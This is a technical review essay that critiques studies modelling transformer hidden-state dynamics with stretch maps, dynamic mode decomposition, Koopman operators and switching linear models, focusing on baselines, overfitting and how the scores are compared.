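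The 256 directions differ between layers. The leading directions turn only slightly from one layer to the next, but the turns add up, and between the first layer and the last these directions cover the whole space. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe a curved surface with about 256 dimensions. Their result does not support using one flat subspace of that size for all layers.

Their map from layer t to a later layer s is

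$$\hat h_s = U_s \Sigma_s \Sigma_t^{-1} U_t^\top h_t.$$

To apply the map, we take the state's coordinates along the directions of layer t, multiply each by the ratio of the two extents, and use the results as coordinates along the directions of layer s. The map is a full-space model because it uses all 1,024 directions, not just the leading 256. Its 24 sets of directions and extents amount to 12.6 million free numbers. This is far fewer than the network's 355 million weights but still a large number, although Sarfati and colleagues describe the map as having few parameters.

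### Why the predicted states match the real ones

The predicted states closely resembled the real ones in plots. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart was right 46–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But much of this agreement follows from how the map is built. Applying it to all the states at layer t gives

$$U_s\Sigma_s\Sigma_t^{-1}U_t^\top\,U_t\Sigma_tV_t^\top = U_s\Sigma_sV_t^\top,$$

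while the real states at layer s are $U_s\Sigma_sV_s^\top$. If we multiply each of these matrices by its own transpose, the V terms cancel and both become $U_s\Sigma_s^2U_s^\top$. The predicted states therefore have exactly the same second moments (average squares and products of coordinates) as the real ones, whatever the network does between the two layers.

Shuffling the passages at layer s would pair each state at layer t with the wrong successor but leave the map unchanged, because shuffling only reorders the rows of $V_s$, which the map does not use.

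How well the map predicts individual states depends on the correlation c between a passage's coordinates along direction i at layer t and direction i at layer s. If the coordinates have mean zero, the map's R² along that direction is 2c − 1. Regression on the same coordinate has an R² of c², but its predictions are less spread out than the real values.

| Correlation c | R² of the stretch map | R² of regression | Spread of regression's predictions ÷ real spread |
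|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The stretch map's predictions have the right spread in every row, including the last, where they are worse than always predicting the mean. Regression predicts at least as well in every row, but its predictions would look too narrow in a plot. A match between the predicted and actual clouds of points is therefore poor evidence that a map predicts individual trajectories.

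The classifier adds little evidence. A linear classifier tries to separate two groups with a flat boundary, but two clouds with the same centre overlap on both sides of any such boundary, even if their shapes differ. The centres nearly coincide here because the prediction errors average close to zero. At most, the agreement shows that the clouds keep a similar shape from layer to layer in ways that second moments don't capture. Sarfati and colleagues also report no test of the map on passages that weren't used to compute the directions.

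### The noise term

Except in the early layers, the errors of individual predictions closely followed a Gaussian distribution, with the same variance in nearly all coordinates and no sign of correlation between coordinates. The variance grew by about 20% with each layer, in proportion to $e^{\lambda s}$ with λ = 0.18.

According to this formula, the variance depends only on the target layer s, not on the starting layer t, so a prediction from one layer back would be no more accurate than one from ten layers back. This is surprising in a residual stream, where each layer adds to the previous state. It may be because many of the 1,024 directions have similar extents, so the SVD can mix them or change their order between layers. The correlation c would then be near zero along those directions even if the states had barely moved, and the error would be large however many layers apart s and t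 are.

Sarfati and colleagues then interpolated the directions and extents between layers to get an equation in continuous time:

$$dh = G(t)\,h\,dt + \sqrt{\alpha\lambda e^{\lambda t}}\;dW.$$

G(t) gives the rate of rotation and stretching, dW is a small random step, and α sets the size of the noise. Equations of this kind, called Langevin equations, originally described particles drifting through a fluid while its molecules collide with them. Simulations started at layer 12 closely reproduced the distribution of real states over the next four layers in the planes of the leading directions.

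However, the equation adds too little noise over short distances. Its noise starts at zero and builds up, so the variance it adds over one layer is proportional to $e^{\lambda(t+1)} - e^{\lambda t}$. The measured variance of a one-layer prediction error is proportional to $e^{\lambda(t+1)}$. With λ = 0.18, the equation adds only about a sixth of the measured noise, ignoring the small effect of stretching during the step.

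### Untrained and newer models

As a control, Sarfati and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values. The trajectories became nearly parallel straight lines, the errors were far from Gaussian, and their variance no longer followed the formula. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories stopped advancing at layer 12 and only spread out. The noise pattern therefore comes from training, whereas the match in second moments follows from algebra that applies equally to an untrained network. Random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer.

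The pattern also held in Llama 2 7B. In Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, it held until the last layer, where the error was much larger than expected. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have changed the first and last layers most. But fine-tuning is probably not needed to explain the last-layer error, because Kayal and Dashti found a poor linear fit at the last layer in seven base models, which had no instruction tuning.

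### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid dynamics, does use the pairs of states. It has five steps:

1. Put the states in the columns of a matrix X, and put each state's successor in the same column of a matrix Y.
2. Compute the SVD of X and keep the first r directions, so that $X \approx U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top$.
3. Calculate the r × r matrix $\tilde A = U_r^\top Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1}$, which maps a state's r coordinates to those of its successor.
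4. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of $\tilde A$.
5. Convert each eigenvector into a direction in the full space, called a mode: $\phi = Y V_r\Sigma_r^{-1}w$.

The second and third steps amount to principal-component regression, usually without centring. DMD can therefore also drop a low-variance direction that the next state depends on. The usual ways of choosing r don't prevent this. *A Neural Operator based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2025), for example, suggests a variance threshold such as 95%.

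*Learning to Optimize with Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) explains that each mode's eigenvalue, λ, indicates whether the mode grows, decays or oscillates. If λ = 0.9, the mode shrinks by 10% per step, to about 35% of its original size after ten steps. If λ is complex with an angle of 30°, the mode completes a cycle every 12 steps.

This reading assumes that every layer applies the same rule, but a transformer's layers apply different ones. Suppose a one-dimensional state doubles at odd layers and halves at even ones, giving 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on. A single slope fitted to all the transitions is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8, which suggests steady decay, although the state always returns to its starting value. The shared linear rule also fits badly, even though each layer is linear.

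### The Koopman operator

The theory behind DMD applies to nonlinear systems too. Consider

$$x' = 0.9x, \qquad y' = 0.5y + x^2.$$

The second equation is nonlinear, but if we add $z = x^2$ as a third coordinate, the system becomes

$$x' = 0.9x, \qquad y' = 0.5y + z, \qquad z' = 0.81z,$$

which is exactly linear. The Koopman operator extends this idea to all functions of the state. If F is the rule that gives the next state, the operator turns a function g(h) into g(F(h)), the value that g will have one step later. It is linear even if F isn't, because the next value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their next values.

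Most nonlinear systems, however, need infinitely many functions. Three were enough in the example because the next value of each is a combination of the three current values, so they meet the closure condition, applied here to functions instead of directions. Ordinary DMD uses only the state's own coordinates as functions, so it can approximate the Koopman operator poorly when the system is strongly nonlinear. *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026) applies the theory and DMD to neural networks and argues that a linear view makes the networks easier to understand and control.

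### One linear map for all layers

Kayal and Dashti applied DMD with r = 100 to models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and fitted one map per subject to all layers together. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and D = 2,048, this gave 3,600 transitions per subject. The fit varied greatly with depth:

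| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | R² |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The other models had a similar profile. Kayal and Dashti conclude that transformers are nearly linear in their middle layers, with the nonlinearity concentrated near the first and last layers.

The R² of 0.99 is less impressive next to the persistence baseline. The same formula, one minus the squared relative error, converts DMD's average error of 0.190 on five of the subjects to an R² of about 0.96, and persistence's 0.245 to about 0.94. An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a relative error of 10%, which persistence would match at any layer that changes the state by 10% of its length. The baseline's error is averaged over all layers, so it doesn't show how much of the interior R² comes from states that barely change.

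The average also depends heavily on a few layers. Converting the values in the table back to errors gives 1.02, 0.81 and 0.72 for the first three transitions and 0.52 for the last. These four transitions, out of 36, account for nearly half of the average error of 0.184 over all 57 subjects.

Kayal and Dashti measured the errors on the same transitions they used to fit the map, not on held-out prompts. DMD's squared error is about 40% lower than persistence's, but persistence has no parameters to fit. With 100 inputs and n independent transitions, the squared error of least squares is higher on new data than on the training data by a factor of about 1/(1 − 100/n)². With n = 3,600, the increase is only 6%. But if the transitions were equivalent to fewer than about 440 independent ones, DMD would lose its advantage over persistence. This is possible because the transitions come from only 100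 prompts.

Kayal and Dashti don't report a full-rank fit, so their results don't show whether 100 dimensions are better than 2,048. Testing this would require held-out prompts, because a full-rank map would always fit the training data at least as well. A rank-100 map is also at a disadvantage against persistence, because its predictions are confined to 100 dimensions while persistence keeps all 2,048 coordinates of the current state. Fitting the change $h_{l+1} - h_l$ instead would remove this disadvantage, since the prediction would be the full current state plus a learned rank-100 correction.

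They compared DMD with a nonlinear version based on Gaussian functions of the distance between states. The nonlinear version's best error was 0.64, which they take as a reason to prefer the linear map. But that is also far worse than persistence's 0.245, so the nonlinear model was a bad one, and beating it is weak evidence that the layers are linear.

### Separate maps for separate layers

The first few layers could still be linear despite the poor fit. In the doubling-and-halving example, every layer was linear and the shared rule still failed. A map fitted to all 36 transitions mostly reflects the 30 or so in the interior. Least squares also gives more weight to larger states, and states generally grow with depth.

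Fits to individual layers suggest the opposite trend. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) whitened the states and fitted a separate DMD map to each layer. They divided each map's error by the size of the change between layers, which is the error of persistence. From the first third of the network to the last third, this ratio rose from 0.52 to 0.71 in the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.45 to 0.72 in Llama 2 7B. On this measure, the early layers are the easiest to approximate with a linear map, although averaging over a third of the network could hide a bad fit at the first layer.

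These ratios come from little data. Kim and colleagues used 32 prompts of at most 64 tokens, but only four or eight of the prompts were distinct. Repeated prompts produce identical states, so there were at most 512 different states, compared with D = 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. An unrestricted linear map would fit that many states perfectly. The ratios therefore depend on how much the method restricts the map, and don't establish how linear each layer is.

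*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence for fitting layers separately, because it tests on held-out transitions. Using a model with extra terms, described below, it compares a single map for all the analysed layers with a separate map for each. The single map's predictions were 39% worse in GPT-2 small, 22% worse in Gemma 2 2B and 16% worse in Qwen3-8B-Base. With separate maps, however, each is fitted to fewer transitions, and no single set of eigenvalues describes the whole network.

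### Modes as a fingerprint of the topic

Kayal and Dashti were more interested in comparing subjects than in prediction. For each subject, they took the K modes that contributed most to reconstructing the states and treated the subspace spanned by those modes as the subject's fingerprint. They used the angles between subspaces to measure how close they were. With K = 50, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities, 72% of the time. They also compared these neighbours with those found from the meaning of the subjects' names.

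| Modes kept (K) | Nearest neighbour in the same category | At least one of the three nearest neighbours shared with the name-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 19% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 30 | 72% | 74% |
| 50 | 72% | 75% |
| 100 | 72% | 74% |
| Chance | 24% | 16% |

Among the exceptions, college computer science, econometrics and computer security all had machine learning as one of their three nearest neighbours. Kayal and Dashti think the model may use similar quantitative reasoning for all of them.

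To test whether the fingerprints were stable, they split each subject's prompts into two halves of 50 and computed a fingerprint from each. For 97% of subjects, the closest match to the first half's fingerprint was the second half's fingerprint for the same subject, compared with about 2% by chance. The rate was between 93% and 100% in all seven models.

These results show that the subspaces are reproducible and depend on the topic, but not that the dynamics are what distinguish the topics. With K = 100, the fingerprint includes every mode and spans all the possible outputs of the fitted map, so the eigenvalues no longer affect it. Nearly every state is both the successor of one state and the predecessor of another, so this subspace should be close to the span of the first 100 directions of an ordinary SVD. Since its scores match those for K = 50, PCA alone might do as well. Kayal and Dashti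 acknowledge that they did not compare their fingerprints with a topic's average state or its principal subspace.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch a token. It also has a class token, which collects information for classifying the image, and sometimes extra tokens called registers. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) averaged the states within each type of token, scaled them to length 1 and fitted DMD with r = 10. The eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, mostly near the positive real axis. The class token's eigenvalues were closest to 1, while the patch tokens' were smaller and varied more in angle. The updates in the last layers had an effective rank of about six.

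Jacobs and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues as weak contraction, meaning that nearby trajectories slowly converge. But regression produces eigenvalues below 1 even without contraction. If a coordinate has the same average square before and after a step, its least-squares slope equals the correlation between the two values, which is below 1 whenever the prediction is imperfect. Scaling the states to a fixed length brings the fit closer to this case.

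Their perturbation experiment is stronger evidence. They added a small disturbance at one layer and measured how much it changed the state's final direction. For patch tokens, the effect faded roughly exponentially with the number of remaining layers, as contraction predicts. For the class token, disturbances in late layers had a larger effect than those in earlier layers, which doesn't fit simple contraction, even though its DMD eigenvalues were closest to 1.

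They also tested whether a network could reuse the same computation at many layers. They replaced the layers of DINOv2, an image model, with three transformer blocks, each applied several times in a row. When they trained the blocks only to predict each layer from the true previous layer, the full chain classified 3.9% of ImageNet images correctly. Training the blocks on their own predictions as well raised this to 72.7%, and further improvements raised it to 83.0%, close to the original model's 84.5%. These blocks are nonlinear and much larger than a DMD map, but the results show that one-step accuracy can be misleading. Kayal and Dashti report only one-step errors, which don't show how well their map would do over several layers.

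In smaller experiments, untrained vision transformers were easier to imitate with reused blocks than trained transformers were. Simple dynamics across layers can therefore come from the architecture, so finding them in a trained model is not by itself evidence that the model learned them.

### Predicting failed training runs

Kim and colleagues used their per-layer maps to predict, before training, whether a transformer would diverge. A run counted as diverged if its loss or gradients exceeded a set limit. Their predictor is the share of eigenvalues with a magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05. They argue that when many eigenvalues are close to 1, the layers do little to damp disturbances, so noise from training can build up.

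On a synthetic memory task, this share ranked a diverged run above a successful one 99.5% of the time. The best gradient-based predictor reached 75.8% and needed the first 500 steps of training.

Most of that success comes from the difference between networks with and without normalisation layers. None of the 130 runs with these layers diverged, while 81 of the 84 without them did. Predicting that every network without normalisation will diverge gives a score of 98.9% (counting ties as half), which is within the 95% confidence interval for the eigenvalue method. To show that the eigenvalues add information, Kim and colleagues would need to use them to predict which runs diverge within one type of network.

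Their intervention is more convincing. They added a training penalty that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and keeps the share of eigenvalues near 1 within a target range. In networks without normalisation and with high learning rates, the penalty reduced the number of diverged runs from 16 of 24 to 3. With other penalties that used similar compute, at least 11 runs diverged. Using only one half of the penalty left 8 or 10 diverged runs, depending on the half, so the share near 1 is only part of the explanation.

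### Attention as an input

The models so far treat the influence of other tokens as noise. Dhor and Chen include it as an input and also enlarge the state with extra functions, as Koopman theory suggests. They fit

$$\Psi(h_{l+1}) \approx A_l\,\Psi(h_l) + B_l\,u_l$$

separately at each layer, where $u_l$ is the output of attention. Ψ(h) is a list of functions of the state, typically 32 in their main tests. Some are its coordinates along leading principal directions, and others are waves along random directions, which allow the model to represent nonlinear effects.

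The choice of functions affects which behaviour the fitted model can describe. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the state's length to the set, an eigenvalue close to the measured growth per layer appeared in all three of their networks. In GPT-2 small, the eigenvalue was 1.137 and the measured growth factor was 1.111.

Using too many input dimensions can also cause overfitting. Dhor and Chen had 100,000 to a million samples, but using all 4,096 dimensions of the attention output in Qwen3-8B-Base would have left only about 1.5 samples per parameter. They note that the model interpolates the data at that ratio, so they kept only the first 64 principal directions of the attention output.

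They justify this with an effective rank of 10.8 for the attention output in that model. Effective rank here is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction, so the largest direction holds about 9% of the variance. This doesn't imply that 11 directions hold most of it, and the 64 directions could still leave out a good deal of what attention contributes.

Treating attention as an outside input is also a choice, because the network computes it partly from the state itself. Suppose the part of attention that the state predicts is CΨ(h), and v is the rest, so that u = CΨ(h) + v. Then

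$$A\Psi(h) + Bu = (A + BC)\,\Psi(h) + Bv.$$

Both sides make the same predictions, but the matrix applied to the state is A on the left and A + BC on the right, and these generally have different eigenvalues. A describes how the state would change if attention were held fixed, while A + BC includes the attention that usually goes with that state. Switching between them moved the eigenvalues 5 to 9 times as much as refitting on a different half of the data. Eigenvalues from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies treat attention the same way.

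The eigenvalues became more consistent with more data, though slowly in some models. At the measured rates, halving the gap between two independent estimates takes about four times as much data in Qwen3-8B-Base and 11 times as much in GPT-2 small.

The modes themselves were much less stable. Dhor and Chen tested them on prompts in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives something. They selected the 16 modes that most influenced the answer, but sets selected from different samples of data had a median agreement of only 0.29, where 1 means identical subspaces. Removing the top eight modes at layer 9 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 25%, while removing the top eight principal components reduced it by 60%. Removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%.

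Another of their experiments compared principal components with Koopman modes for predicting the state k layers ahead from 8 to 64 directions of the current state. They scored each subspace from 0, for the best possible one of that size, to 1, for a random one. Principal components were better by 0.48 one layer ahead. The gap shrank to 0.12 nine layers ahead, but Koopman modes never did better.

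## Fitting the change from one reasoning step to the next

A model of reasoning steps can't rely on the built-in resemblance between neighbouring layers, because states at successive sentence ends lack it. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), which switches between several linear rules, to about 40,000 changes in the final-layer state from one sentence end to the next. They fitted it both in 40 principal components and in the full space, so their paper is the most direct comparison of the two so far.

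### Sentence-end states from eight models

The eight open models range from Gemma 2B to Llama 2 70B. Carson and Reisizadeh name eight benchmarks, though they give the number as seven in the abstract. The tasks include school maths, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They dropped every transition in which the state moved by 10 "normalized units" or less, a scale they don't explain. The filter can't be used in a real forecast because it depends on the next state. It also removes the steps that persistence predicts best.

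The first 40 principal components hold about 50% of the variance, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were computed from the states (main text) or from the changes between states (appendix). The two subspaces can be very different. For example, a direction that separates maths problems from trivia questions may have high variance across the states but contribute almost nothing to the changes if each answer stays on one topic.

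The evidence for several regimes comes from the errors of the global fit, a single linear rule fitted to all transitions, which had an R² of 0.51. A histogram of the error lengths had several peaks, and neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution could match it. Carson and Reisizadeh then projected the errors onto the 40 components and sorted them into four Gaussian clusters. They suggest that the clusters represent phases of reasoning such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, and getting stuck in a failure loop. They don't report testing these labels against the text.

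Several peaks could also appear without any phases if the histogram pools the eight models. If the coordinates of the error are independent with variance 1, the error's length is close to √D, which is about 45 for Gemma 2B, 64 for Mistral 7B and 91 for Llama 2 70B. The spread around each of these values is less than 1, so a pooled histogram would have a separate peak for each width. Projecting onto 40 dimensions removes the effect of width, but not differences in the scale of the models' activations. Plotting each model separately would show whether pooling causes the peaks.

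### The switching model

The SLDS has a hidden regime $Z_t$, a number from 1 to 4. The regime at the next step depends only on the current one, with probabilities given by a 4 × 4 matrix T. Let $x_t = V_k^\top h_t$ stand for the 40 kept coordinates. When $Z_t = i$, the state changes by

$$h_{t+1} - h_t = V_k\,(M_i x_t + b_i) + \text{Gaussian noise with covariance } \Sigma_i.$$

Each regime has its own 40 × 40 matrix M, offset b and noise covariance Σ, while all four share the directions $V_k$. Multiplying by $V_k^\top$ gives the rule for $x_t$, and removing the kept part gives the rule for everything else, which we can call $w_t$:

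$$x_{t+1} = (I+M_i)\,x_t + b_i + \text{noise}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \text{noise}.$$

The model therefore predicts no change outside the subspace, whatever the regime. Ignoring $w_t$ when forecasting $x_{t+1}$ is safe only if leakage is small.

"No change" is a questionable default for the discarded coordinates at sentence ends. If a coordinate has constant variance and correlation c between successive sentences, this default has an R² of 2c − 1, the same as Sarfati and colleagues' stretch map, so it predicts worse than the mean does whenever c is below 0.5. Shrinking the coordinate towards its mean would avoid this, and a single shrinkage factor for all the discarded directions would add one parameter. The default matters even more in long simulations because, with noise outside the subspace, w follows a random walk and its variance grows at every step.

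The model is called an SLDS, but it belongs to a simpler class. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) defines an SLDS as having a continuous state that is observed only through noisy measurements. When the state itself is recorded, as activations are, the model is a switching autoregression, which is much easier to fit. *Switching Autoregressive Low-rank Tensor Models* (Lee, Warrington and colleagues) explains that exact inference in a true SLDS is intractable, because the number of possible regime sequences grows exponentially with time and each one implies a different distribution over the hidden state. In a switching autoregression, an efficient algorithm can compute the regime probabilities exactly.

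### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

If we knew the regime of every transition, we could fit each rule by ordinary least squares. If we knew the rules, we could work out which regime probably produced each transition. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the rules.
2. Calculate the probability that each transition belongs to each regime. The forward–backward algorithm does this with one pass that gathers evidence from earlier states and another that gathers evidence from later ones.
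3. Refit each regime's M and b by weighted least squares. A transition with an 80% probability of belonging to a regime counts as 0.8 of a transition in that regime's fit. The weighted errors give the new Σ, and the expected number of switches gives the new T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters or the likelihood stop changing.

The directions $V_k$ stay fixed throughout. No round of EM can lower the likelihood of the training data, but it may stop at a local maximum, where small changes make the fit worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. The documentation for statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models* warns that switching models often have many local maxima, and its example uses 20 random starting points. Carson and Reisizadeh don't mention multiple starts for any of their models.

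### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the model matter, Carson and Reisizadeh removed them in turn and measured performance on held-out data. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lower when a model assigns higher probability density to those data.

| Model | Regimes | Learned drift acts in | R² | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full switching model | 4 | 40 dimensions | 0.74 | 78 |
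| No projection | 4 | All D dimensions | 0.60 | 210 |
| Single regime | 1 | 40 dimensions | 0.58 | 155 |
| Global linear model | 1 | All D dimensions | 0.51 | 180 |
| No state-dependent drift (M = 0) | 4 | 40 dimensions, constant offsets only | 0.35 | 290 |

Models with projection have a higher R² than those without, both with one regime (0.58 against 0.51) and with four (0.74 against 0.60). The scores have no error bars, and elsewhere the paper reports a held-out R² of 0.68, not 0.74, for the main model without explaining the difference. At 0.68, its lead over the unprojected four-regime model would shrink from 0.14 to 0.08. The global linear model's R² is 0.51 in both places, and Carson and Reisizadeh mark it as a reference value in the table, so it may come from the earlier exploratory fit rather than the same test set.

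The last row allows a rough comparison with the persistence baseline, which the paper otherwise lacks. The model reduces to that baseline when M = 0 and all offsets are zero. Fitting the offsets should help or make little difference, so persistence probably scores no more than about 0.35 on the same data. By that standard, even the projected model with a single regime predicts real movement, which is much stronger evidence of learned dynamics than an R² of 0.99 between layers that barely change the state.

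### Which coordinates the scores cover

The R² values of 0.74 and 0.60 are comparable only if both models predict the same quantities. Carson and Reisizadeh state that R² is computed over the 40 projected coordinates in their transfer and belief tests, but they don't say what it is computed over in the table above.

The table suggests that the projected models' scores don't cover the full space. Suppose they did, and that the 40 components hold half of the squared change between states, as the appendix claims. The projected model predicts no change outside the subspace, so its error is at least half of persistence's, even if it makes no mistakes inside the subspace. Its error is 26% of the variance, so persistence's error is at most 52%, which means an R² of at least 0.48. But the model without state-dependent drift, which should do about as well as persistence or better, has an R² of only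 0.35. If the components instead hold half of the variance in the states, the contradiction can be avoided, but only if persistence has a much higher R² in the discarded directions (at least 0.48) than in the kept ones (at most 0.22).

If the projected models are scored on 40 coordinates and the unprojected model on all D, the difference between their scores could come entirely from the choice of coordinates. Suppose the leading 40 directions hold half of the variance, and a projected model and an unprojected model both have an R² of 0.74 there. If the unprojected model has an R² of 0.46 in the remaining directions, it would score 0.60 overall and look worse than the projected model, even though it predicts the leading directions equally well and the others too. Both models should therefore be scored in $V_k$, after projecting the unprojected model's forecasts onto it, and also in the full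 space.

The likelihoods are even harder to compare. A density over 2,048 coordinates and a density over 40 have different units, and each additional independent Gaussian coordinate with standard deviation s changes the average NLL by 1.42 + ln s. Going from 40 coordinates to 2,048 would add about 2,850 to the NLL if s = 1 and subtract about 1,770 if s = 0.1. The reported gap of 132 between the projected and unprojected models is much smaller than either change.

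*to transform or not to transform* (2020) derives a correction for comparing likelihoods before and after a transformation, but it requires an invertible transformation, and a projection isn't invertible because it discards coordinates. The published equation has noise in all D dimensions, but the fitting procedure in the appendix estimates Σ only for the 40 kept coordinates, so the fitted model assigns no density to the rest. A valid comparison could use only the kept coordinates. If an unprojected regime predicts a Gaussian with mean $\hat h$ and covariance Σ, its prediction for those coordinates is a Gaussian with mean $V_k^\top\hat h$ and covariance $V_k^\top\Sigma V_k$, which gives both models a 40-dimensional likelihood.

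The likelihoods of the three models confined to 40 dimensions can be compared with each other, and they suggest that regimes help describe the noise. Going from one regime to four lowers the error from 42% to 26% of the variance. If that improvement applied equally to all 40 coordinates and nothing else changed, it would lower the NLL by about 10 per transition, or about 40 over a typical four-step trajectory. The table shows a drop of 77. The paper doesn't specify what these totals cover, but if they cover single transitions or four-step trajectories, much of the gain must come from letting each regime have its own noise covariance.

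### Does the unprojected model overfit?

Carson and Reisizadeh conclude from the table that learning the drift directly in the full space leads to overfitting or captures too much noise. A good argument for this is that every projected model is a special case of the unprojected one, with the full matrix set to $V_k M V_k^\top$. If the noise is equally flexible in both, the best unprojected fit therefore has at least as high a likelihood on the training data as the best projected fit. If it does worse on the same held-out coordinates, the problem is in the estimation.

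The size of the gap is also consistent with overfitting. Suppose the best possible rule in each regime has an R² of 0.74 and each regime has 10,000 independent transitions, a quarter of the collection. The formula for the excess error of least squares then predicts a held-out R² of 0.67 for D = 2,048 and 0.56 for D = 4,096. The reported 0.60 lies between the two. Overfitting should also be worse with four regimes than with one, since each regime has less data, and projection does help more with four (0.14) than with one (0.07).

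Work on other kinds of data also supports limiting the rank of the dynamics. Lee and colleagues warn that switching autoregressions are prone to overfitting because their number of parameters grows with the square of the data's dimension. In one of their comparisons, which also let predictions depend on several past observations, the unrestricted model had 145,200 parameters and an SLDS had 2,800. In a simulation with rank-4 dynamics, the low-rank model in *Time-varying Autoregression with Low Rank Tensors* (2019) recovered the dynamics better than separate full-rank or reduced-rank regressions on successive windows. This test favoured the low-rank model because the simulated dynamics were low-rank by design. Both papers also learn their low-rank structure while fitting the dynamics, so they support limiting the rank more than they support using PCA to do it.

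Overfitting is only one possible cause of the unprojected model's low score. The model's training score would help to identify the cause, but Carson and Reisizadeh don't report it.

| Explanation for the gap | Unprojected model on training data | Unprojected model on held-out data, kept coordinates only |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Better than the projected model | Worse |
| EM stopped at a poor solution | Possibly no better | Worse |
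| The scores cover different coordinates | Could be better or worse | About as good, or better |

A poor solution is a serious possibility because EM assigns transitions to regimes more sharply in high dimensions. Suppose one regime fits a transition slightly better than another, by 0.01 in log-likelihood per coordinate. Over 40 coordinates this adds up to 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so the transition counts substantially towards both regimes. Over 2,048 coordinates it adds up to about 20, or odds of nearly 800 million to 1. After the first round, EM therefore assigns almost every transition entirely to one regime, and that assignment may never change. The final regimes depend heavily on the initial guess, so trying many starting points matters more for the unprojected model than for the projected one.

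The published fitting procedure also fails when data are scarce. It updates M and b by inverting a matrix without a ridge penalty. With only about 5,000 transitions per language model, neither that matrix nor the estimated noise covariance has an inverse for Llama 2 70B. Carson and Reisizadeh must have restricted the unprojected model to narrower networks, added a penalty, simplified the covariance or changed the procedure in some other way, but they don't say which, and the score of 0.60 depends on that choice.

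*EM in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Draper, Elliott and colleagues, 2005) addresses the related problem of fitting mixtures of Gaussians to images with more dimensions than samples. Its version of EM represents the Gaussians in the space that the samples span, without compressing it further, and converged on data where low-dimensional methods did not. An unprojected fit may therefore work if the method is suitably adapted.

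A fair comparison would fit the unprojected model with a ridge penalty tuned on validation data, preferably one that pulls the matrix towards "no change", as the projected equation does outside its subspace. Lee and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how best to regularise such models, which partly excuses the lack of this comparison. The experiment supports projection over one unprojected fit whose details are unknown, but it is weaker evidence against fitting in the full space in general.

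### Regimes inferred from the future

The switching model's advantage over the single-regime model, 0.74 against 0.58, depends on how it identifies the current regime. The statsmodels documentation distinguishes filtered regime probabilities, which use data only up to the present, from smoothed probabilities, which use the whole series. Smoothed probabilities are appropriate for fitting a model or describing a trajectory afterwards, but not for scoring a forecast, because they are calculated using the next state.

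Using the next state to estimate the regime can greatly inflate the forecast's R². Suppose a state changes by +3 or −3 at random, plus noise with variance 1. The sign can't be predicted from past states, so the best forecast of the change is zero, which has an R² of 0. But a regime probability computed using the next state almost always identifies the sign, and predicting +3 or −3 accordingly gives an R² of about 0.9.

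Carson and Reisizadeh predict the next state by averaging the four rules' predictions, weighted by the regime probabilities. In their results section, they define these probabilities using only the states up to $h_t$, which would make the forecasts legitimate. But in the same sentence they say they obtained the probabilities by forward–backward inference, whose backward pass uses later states, and in the appendix they define them using the whole trajectory. Both definitions use the same symbol, so it isn't clear which one produced the scores.

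The short trajectories raise some concern about the switching model's overall R² of 0.74. With 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 transitions, about a quarter of the transitions are the first in their trajectory. For these, there is no earlier transition from which to infer the regime, so a forecast made without seeing the outcome has to average the four linear rules with fixed weights, which amounts to a single linear rule. The switching model should then do about as well as the single-regime model on these transitions. To reach 0.74 overall, it would need an R² of about 0.79 on the others, after seeing only one to three earlier steps in a typical trajectory. That is possible if regimes last a long time and are easy to tell apart, but it would be difficult.

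An SLDS can forecast without using later reasoning steps. *Reasoning as a Dynamical System* (Abbas) uses one with three modes to monitor reasoning in progress, updating the mode probabilities at each step. It performed about as well as strong alternatives on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Its observations are scores that another model gives to each reasoning step, not activations, so the result provides little evidence about activation subspaces.

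This uncertainty affects the comparison of regimes more than the comparison of the projected and unprojected models, which both have four regimes. It could still distort the comparison of those two models, because the next state identifies its regime more sharply when it has more coordinates. Smoothing might therefore improve the unprojected model's apparent fit most, in which case its true disadvantage would be greater than 0.14. The NLL is less affected because its standard calculation predicts each regime from the past before using the next state.

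### Transfer between tasks and models

Carson and Reisizadeh also trained switching models on one language model and one task, then tested them on others. The ranges below combine results from four training sets.

| Tested on | R² | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same task | 0.69–0.74 | 75–95 |
| Same model, different task | 0.60–0.66 | 110–145 |
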